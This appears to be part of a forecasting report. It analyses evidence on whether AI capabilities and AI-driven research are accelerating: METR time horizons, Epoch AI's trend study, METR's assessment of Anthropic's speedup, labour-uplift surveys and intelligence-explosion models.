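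That may explain why the gap between the two horizons has grown well beyond the four to six times of 2025. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50 percent success and one hour at 80 percent. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80 percent series had already returned to slower growth after o3, and another said that some METR staff suspected the recent 50 percent figures were noisy. If they were right, the 50 percent series overstated progress in early 2026.

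METR's November update added much longer tasks, and open-ended ones that no computer can mark. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require the kind of judgement that AI research needs, and a longer time horizon on coding tasks would not show whether models were getting better at them.

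### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful study of the public record. It covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's 50 percent horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index of results on WeirdML, a coding test with tight limits.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line, which means a constant pace, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can always fit past data, so they judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated.

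On the first three measures, progress from 2023 onward clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Two separate lines gave the best predictions overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results that predate reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

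This acceleration coincided with the reasoning models of 2024, when AI was contributing little to research, so new training methods are a better explanation than automated research. Epoch AI can't say which methods mattered most, because companies adopted several within a few months. It also can't say whether the faster pace is constant or still increasing, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data about as well as the two lines did.

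### What choosing a breakpoint does

Claims of acceleration are usually based on comparing growth before and after some date, called the breakpoint, and the choice of date can make acceleration appear or disappear. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year and a new model comes out every three months. One model gains an extra 4 points, perhaps because its developer paid for an unusually large training run, and the index then returns to rising by 10 points a year.

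| Breakpoint | Last model included | Growth after the breakpoint | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last model before the jump | The model that jumped | 26 points a year | 2.6 times |
| Last model before the jump | Six months after the jump | 15.3 points a year | 1.5 times |
| One year before the jump | Six months after the jump | 12.7 points a year | 1.3 times |
| The model that jumped | Six months after the jump | 10 points a year | None |

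All four rows describe the same models. The largest figure comes from measuring right after the jump, which is also when people are most likely to write about it. Epoch AI's two lines largely avoid this problem because they estimate the jump and the slope separately, using many models on each side.

Claims about 2026 rest on fewer models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, outside estimates put it on the existing trend of the public ECI, but on Anthropic's internal version it looked like six months of progress in two months. Todd pointed out that the public estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores. He thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. A larger run would bring progress forward without making the next model arrive sooner.

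METR later found that Anthropic had progressed roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits it well (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

### A steady rise across many kinds of work

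Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT examined thousands of real tasks from across the US economy and found that AI's ability was rising quickly but smoothly, according to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026). A smooth rise gives workers and governments more warning than the alternative the researchers considered, a series of crashing waves in which AI suddenly masters a group of tasks.

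METR's own curve also implies a gradual rise, even though the horizon doubles every few months. Suppose that a model's 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long as its 50 percent horizon. Success on tasks of any given length is then 20 percent when the 50 percent horizon is a fifth of that length, and 80 percent when it is five times that length. To raise success from 20 to 80 percent, the horizon has to grow 25-fold, or by about 4.6 doublings, which takes roughly 17 months at the current pace and 33 months at the old one.

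An average over thousands of tasks can hide sudden changes in particular ones. If AI succeeds reliably at some tasks and never at others, as it often does on METR's tests, the average will rise smoothly as tasks switch one by one from failure to success. A translator or bookkeeper whose job is mostly one task might therefore see an abrupt change where an economist studying the whole labour market would see a steady rise.

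### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Naam estimates that on 1 September 2026 the best model would have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. He estimates the horizon for real work at about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and about 9 minutes from Google's. The test horizon is 133 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 177 times as long as the Google estimate.

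OpenAI published figures on how coding agents affect its research in *Research acceleration* (2026). Working without human help, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Results varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after its training). Google concluded in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, that AI was automating some parts of its AI research but that people remained involved, and that the process had not accelerated significantly from end to end.

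Naam lists three replies to his argument: the ECI may be the wrong index to use, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the companies' tasks may be impossible.

The objection to the index has some merit. Naam calculated the 26.7-hour horizon from ECI scores rather than taking it from a METR measurement, and the conversion magnifies small errors. An error of 0.2 units on the index's original scale doubles the horizon under the formula from Ho and colleagues. METR's own results suggest a lower figure. Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about one hour in February, and doubling that every 3.6 months would give about 4 hours by September. Todd's projection of 6 hours for Mythos Preview in April would give about 15 at the same rate. These estimates are still 20 to 75 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a better conversion would shrink the gap but not close it.

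Naam also compares the companies' results with test horizons for the same models, which lowers the ratios to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. About a factor of four in his headline figures therefore seems to come from comparing the best model anywhere with the weaker models used at work. Anthropic's possible lead can't explain the rest. Anthropic's own agents may do better on real work, but as Naam complains, the company has not published comparable data.

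The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious for a horizon at 80 percent. METR checks that its tasks work, but a real request may depend on a file that the agent can't open or an idea that turns out to be wrong. If a share q of the tasks is impossible, METR's formula becomes

probability of success = (1 − q) × σ(β × (log h − log t))

where h is now the 50 percent horizon on the possible tasks. To succeed at 80 percent of all tasks, the agent has to do much better than 80 percent on the possible ones, and it can manage that only on very short tasks. The table again assumes an 80 percent horizon one fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon when every task is possible.

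| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the others | Effect on the 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 percent | None |
| 10 percent | 89 percent | 2.2 times shorter |
| 15 percent | 94 percent | 5 times shorter |
| 19 percent | 98.8 percent | 32 times shorter |
| 20 percent | 100 percent | No horizon at any length |

If 19 percent of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that alone would account for almost all of the 33-fold gap. A ratio at 80 percent success is therefore a poor measure of how far real work lags behind tests, unless someone has removed the impossible tasks.

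OpenAI's result for two-to-four-hour tasks allows a more reliable comparison. If 19 percent of those tasks were impossible, the agents succeeded at about 57 percent of the rest, which corresponds to a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours on the same curve. If every task was possible, the horizon was a little over 2 hours. The working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks is roughly 10 to 17 times as long as these estimates. The comparison is still rough because OpenAI's agents may also have used other models.

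Some of this remaining gap probably exists because METR and OpenAI measure task length by different people's time. METR's contractors are new to each task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and would finish the same job sooner. If OpenAI's researchers were three times as fast, a job that takes them 4 hours would count as 12 hours on METR's scale. The rest reflects the work itself. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

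### A fixed gap or a growing one

If horizons on real work are 10 to 33 times shorter than on tests but double just as often, real work lags tests by 12 to 18 months. Even the 133-fold gap in Naam's headline would mean a delay of only about two years. Such delays would push back a forecast of automated research in 2027, but they would give little support to a forecast that it will arrive in the 2040s.

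Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap between performance on tests and in real work is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If this continued for years, success on tests would be little help in predicting when AI could take over research.

The record covers only four months at one company, and the tasks may have changed in that time. People give an agent harder work once it has succeeded at easier work. A two-hour request in October might therefore be harder than a two-hour request in June, and the measured horizon would grow slowly even if the agents were improving quickly. A rise in the share of impossible requests from 15 to 17 percent would by itself cut the 80 percent horizon by more than a third. A company could settle the question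 by giving each new model the same set of real tasks, with the impossible ones removed.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar, small trial at Epoch AI. Six models did tasks from the organisation's own work, and people graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task.

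GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two models roughly tie at the top of the ECI. This gap is evidence against Naam's use of the index to predict performance at work.

The models mostly erred in judgement. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference limits how much an agent can gain from checking its own work, since it may approve a draft that a colleague would send back.

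However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. A model can also fall short of an employee's standard and still save that employee a lot of time. The trial shows that a top score on the public index in November 2026 did not mean a model could replace a researcher at Epoch AI. Because it covers one organisation at one moment, it can't measure how fast models are improving at such work.

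### Which readings of the trend hold up

The best-supported reading is that AI began improving about twice as fast around 2024 on software and mathematics tasks with checkable answers, and kept up this pace through November 2026. Different statistical methods give similar doubling times, and the ECI, which draws on many other tests, also began rising faster.

The public data are compatible with continued acceleration but don't show it. The case for a further speedup in 2026 depends mainly on what is happening inside Anthropic. The data also don't support treating a 40-hour horizon as the ability to do a week of anyone's job.

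Naam is right that tests overstate how long a task AI can handle at work, though probably by much less than a factor of 133. His other claim, that AI's performance on real work is improving much more slowly than its test scores, would weaken the short-window view more if correct, but the record is still too short to establish it. A forecaster can use METR's trend to predict the next models' results on similar tests. To predict what those models will do in a research laboratory, the forecaster also has to assume how quickly skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that needs judgement, which nobody has yet measured over time.

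## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 depend heavily on both conclusions. Outsiders can partly check the change of pace, but they can't check how much of it was due to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

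### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the assessment between 12 August and 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

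Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered, but not what it covered. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld these details because they could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

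How far to trust METR's judgement depends partly on its ties to AI companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Evidence of faster research could attract both investors and regulators, so it isn't obvious which result the company would prefer.

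### Twice the earlier pace

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Including Anthropic's newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely. METR could place these models on the same timeline as the released ones because it knew when each had become available to most of Anthropic's staff. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate.

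The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks. Under other reasonable choices, METR got estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these alternatives fitted the data about as well as the main analysis.

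When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warns that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make its later progress look fast by comparison.

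METR weighed the index alongside everything else it had seen, including the redacted material. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

### AI's share of the increase

Several things could have made Anthropic faster, and METR confidently ruled out only one, faster growth in training compute. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. METR thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps about 80 percent. It called this judgement substantially uncertain.

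The figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast combines the 80 percent with the index result. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, and AI accounts for 80 percent of that 0.9:

AI-driven acceleration = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Small changes in either input matter, as the same calculation shows for METR's other results.

| Analysis | Total acceleration | AI-driven part if AI explains 80 percent | AI-driven part if AI explains half |
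|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

The two inputs also describe different periods. The 1.9 is an average over the year from October 2025, while the 80 percent is METR's guess for the end of that year. Multiplying them assumes the pace in October 2026 matched the year's average. The current figure would be higher than 1.7 if Anthropic was still speeding up, and lower if much of the gain came in one early jump.

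Anthropic's statements moved in the same direction during 2026. In April it wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace. In the public version of its August risk report, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic also lowered its confidence in that assessment because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. In the private version, the central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

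The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

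Some informed outsiders had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Which parts of research have sped up

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. This fits data Anthropic published in June. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

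Claude has also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

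The evidence about judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had various models propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, rated the model's proposal above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64 percent doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. The Claude judge may also have favoured Claude's proposals, since the models in Epoch AI's trial on its own work rated their own output above better work by people.

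In another project, Anthropic let a group of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable ones in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

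These results are consistent with METR's description of the current state, in which AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers saw "signs of life". Claude's share of the research on Anthropic's automation chart has been rising quickly. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projects that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 if the chart's trends continued. But AI's share of the work is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Redwood Research points out that AI doing 90 percent of the work is worth far less than making everyone at the company ten times faster, because people still have to do the other 10 percent.

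### Why fast researchers bring only modestly faster progress

Faster researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, and their speed doesn't affect the one-third of AI progress that comes from larger training runs.

Greenblatt's model puts this into a formula:

progress = 2/3 × (labour uplift^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45) + 1/3

Here, progress and experimental compute are multiples of what they would have been on the old trend. With compute on trend, progress speeds up much less than researchers do, and it takes a labour uplift of about 5.3 to double the pace. Tadepalli, using Greenblatt's model in his first analysis of METR's findings, calculated that making researchers seven times as fast would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. With its central exponents, the formula gives about 2.3 for the same uplift. Lowering the exponent on labour to about a third, which is within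 the range Greenblatt considers plausible, brings the result down to 1.6.

Cotra starts from a doubling of the overall pace of progress and works backwards to the labour uplift it would require. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the total and about AI's share. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so labour uplift has to be the square of that speedup, between 4 and 9. Finally, she raises the estimate to account for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and the human workforce is not growing any faster to compensate, so AI has to provide increasing uplift to maintain the new pace. Because AI has already been speeding up progress for several months, she puts the uplift needed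 now at about 10.

She compares this to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days of work for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would have much less effect, because colleagues have to coordinate and many steps can't be done in parallel. If her conversion is right, anyone who accepts METR's estimate also has to believe that something close to the time warp has happened at Anthropic.

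### Researchers' reports of their own speed

In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times, which Cotra notes is close to her figure of 10. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a larger poll in March, the median estimate from 130 research staff was about 4 times as much output as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

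People find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source programmers could use AI on some tasks but not others. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. Kwa points out that some of the slowdown was due to inexperience with the tools, which Anthropic's staff are used to. AI has also improved a great deal since then, so the trial is better evidence that people misjudge their speed than that AI fails to help them.

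Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In its survey of 349 technical workers early in 2026, METR asked separately about speed (how long last month's tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful AI made their work). The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question, between 1.4 and 2 times for value. Speed probably came out higher because people use AI for extra, low-value jobs such as building a dashboard. METR also examined the seven people who reported gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public results for two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

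Tadepalli relied on high uplift figures in his first analysis but changed his mind after considering what they imply. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experimental compute, to losing its best AI models. He doubts its staff would accept either trade. He wrote that first analysis in eight hours and thinks it would have taken him a working week without AI, a fivefold speedup. This was a single burst of work unusually well suited to AI, but he might still have answered "five" if asked about his productivity in general. He also suspects people give multiples too freely, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim an increase of 1,100 percent.

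### An estimate from lines of code

Kwa avoids self-reports by using the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merge. That amount was about 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. He uses the eightfold rise to estimate a labour uplift of about 2.8.

This estimate depends little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and discussion. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to the other work as coding gets easier. To produce eight times as much code in the little time left for it, they would need AI to make them at least 23 times as fast at coding, and the time they saved would raise their total output about 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding. A 4.2-fold speedup is then enough to produce eight times as much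 code, and total output rises about threefold.

A bigger problem is that the added code may be worth less per line. If AI helps most with low-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs. Ten programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though with so few people the true figure could be from about 1.2 to 2.6. Also correcting for a factor of 1.8 lowers the uplift to about 2. However, Kwa leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. Even a speedup of 1.3 there would raise his basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. He settles on about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026, well below the polls, although code output was still climbing and the figure for October could be higher.

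### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the company's best models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median answer was 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount. Both answers imply nearly the same labour uplift. In Greenblatt's formula, a team with 30 percent less experimental compute needs a labour uplift of 1.34 to keep its research at the same speed. Converting the headcount answer requires assuming how much larger teams help. Tadepalli's numbers fit the assumption that a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, so losing 40 percent of the staff slows the team by a factor of 1/√0.6, or 1.29.

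An uplift of about 1.3 makes overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that the figures from polls at Anthropic are far too high, though he expects the true uplift to be somewhat above 1.3.

But the survey compares the best models with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025 that was already a capable coding agent, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the total uplift would be 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2. Comparing OpenAI's answer directly with a poll about working without any AI therefore exaggerates the disagreement.

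METR measured acceleration relative to a period that ended in October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers were already using AI. The relevant uplift for checking METR's result is therefore what they have gained since then, rather than their total uplift over working without AI. GPT-5.2 is a little too recent to serve as the baseline, so the OpenAI figure is probably too low for this check, but perhaps not by much.

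The answers are also hypothetical, and people are often reluctant to trade away colleagues or equipment they already have, which would lower their answers. OpenAI's spending suggests that some researchers value the tools highly. Its heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in coding-agent costs, according to Udinmwen. These users may not resemble the median researcher, and Anthropic's experience may be different.

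The table puts the main estimates through Greenblatt's formula with experimental compute on trend. The last column uses his lower exponent for labour.

| Evidence | Labour uplift | Overall progress (exponent 0.55) | Overall progress (exponent 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey, compared with GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic with Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
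| Kwa's estimate from code, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

An AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 3.7 with the central exponent and about 11 with the lower one. All the estimates that don't rely on Anthropic employees rating their own productivity are below 3.7. Kwa's is the closest, and in the summer he thought uplift could reach 3.5 within a year or so. METR's figure is therefore possible on the public evidence, but only if uplift has kept rising quickly, as Kwa expected, and labour matters about as much as Greenblatt assumes.

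### Experimental compute as a rival explanation

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but Tadepalli observes that it did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. He expects this to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does. When AI makes researchers more productive, each of them can make good use of more chips, and he thinks Anthropic would have been foolish not to supply them.

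In Greenblatt's formula, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives no extra help. That 0.24 increase is more than METR's estimate attributes to all causes other than AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 0.9 increase, everything else accounts for only 0.18. Experimental compute about 70 percent above trend would explain all of that 0.18, with none left to attribute to hiring, which one researcher thought most important.

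Extra compute would also reduce the labour uplift needed to explain METR's result. A total acceleration of 1.9 requires an uplift of about 4.7 with compute on trend, but about 2.7 with double the compute, which is close to Kwa's estimate. Tadepalli's explanation therefore removes much of the conflict between the index and the more cautious measures of uplift.

His claim that compute was as important as AI is harder to defend. Under the same formula, it requires a labour uplift of about 2.2 and experimental compute at about 2.6 times its trend level. Kwa puts ordinary compute growth at threefold a year, so Anthropic would have had to increase its experimental compute almost eightfold in one year, or move a great deal of it from other uses. A smaller increase seems more likely. AI would then be the largest single cause, but with less than 80 percent of the credit.

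The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers better at using them, then AI partly caused the purchase. But Anthropic treats automation and extra compute as separate causes in its threshold.

Google DeepMind's progress gives Tadepalli another reason for doubt. Its recent Gemini models have nearly caught up with the public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although DeepMind's reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic's. If AI uplift were now decisive, the company with the best internal models should be pulling away. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. A company can also catch up by spending more or learning from competitors, so DeepMind's progress is weak evidence about any particular size of uplift.

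### Data that would settle the question

Anthropic already has some of the most useful numbers. Quarterly figures for its experimental compute since early 2024 would show whether compute had risen above trend and by how much. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety research, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would also help, because they measure what researchers add more directly than benchmark scores do. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company for its evidence, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal.

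METR recommends that surveys of labour uplift ask about the value of work instead of its speed, and that they question managers or people who study productivity, who may judge more soberly than researchers rating themselves. It would also like a survey in which some participants actually lose their AI tools for a month. In its own survey, the median participant said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep the tools, and people might answer more carefully if they expected to be held to their answers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all asked the same questions, using both "no AI" and October 2025 models as baselines, their results would at least measure the same thing.

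To assess estimates based on code, Kwa would want to know how much time researchers now spend coding and how much useful functionality the extra lines provide. A company could compare the length of AI-written and human-written programs that do the same job, and measure how much of the new code is still in use a few months later.

Later AECI scores will help identify the cause of the acceleration. If AI is driving it, AECI should keep rising at about 1.9 times the old rate or faster as models improve, even in quarters without unusual growth in compute or staff. A return to the old rate would be evidence for a one-time jump. However, models are nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks behind AECI, so Anthropic will need harder ones before the next year of scores can distinguish a real slowdown from benchmarks that have become too easy to measure progress.

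## Whether automated AI research would lead quickly to superhuman AI in every field

If AI has caused most of Anthropic's recent speedup, the feedback loop has started. It could still slow down, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Automated researchers that excel at improving AI might also remain mediocre at medicine or law. A forecast that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything within months therefore assumes both that the loop will keep accelerating and that its gains will spread to other fields.

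Most of the argument about the feedback loop concerns software, because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while chip factories take years to build. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep accelerating without new chips or more human researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could be strong enough to overcome the fact that discoveries get harder to make. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has since worked on several of the models in this debate.

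### The feedback loop in numbers

Suppose AI does all the research and the company adds no chips. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work AI does per unit of computing power. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, but the next doubling also takes more research. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

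1. A doubling of efficiency takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so each one requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
2. After each doubling, twice as many automated researchers share the work.
3. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the time:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much work, and each doubling takes the same time. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

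| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 59 months | 27 years |

With an r of 2, the doubling times add up to 6 / (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. Real systems would reach limits before then. An r of 1 gives steady exponential growth, while with an r of 0.7, progress continues but keeps slowing.

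Whether r exceeds 1 determines what happens eventually, but it is a poor guide to the next few years. With an r of 1.07, ten doublings take 49 months, which is less than a year faster than with an r of 1.

The length of the first doubling can matter more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Such a sudden increase in labour could cut the first doubling to well under six months. If it took one month, every time in the table would be one-sixth as long. Even with an r of 0.7, at which the loop slows down, the first five doublings would take about ten months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace.

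### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in research staff at about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

He compares this with earlier estimates, including one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

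| Estimate | What it covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running and training AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

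Most of the ranges include 1, so the data are compatible with both an explosion and a slowdown. The estimates also depend on which software is studied. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, cites the same study by Erdil and colleagues for a value of about 1.25 across several kinds of software.

The measurements behind these numbers are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, but language models also benefit from work in other fields, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. If research effort across all the relevant fields grew more slowly than the count of language papers, the true r is higher than their estimate. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them could raise r further.

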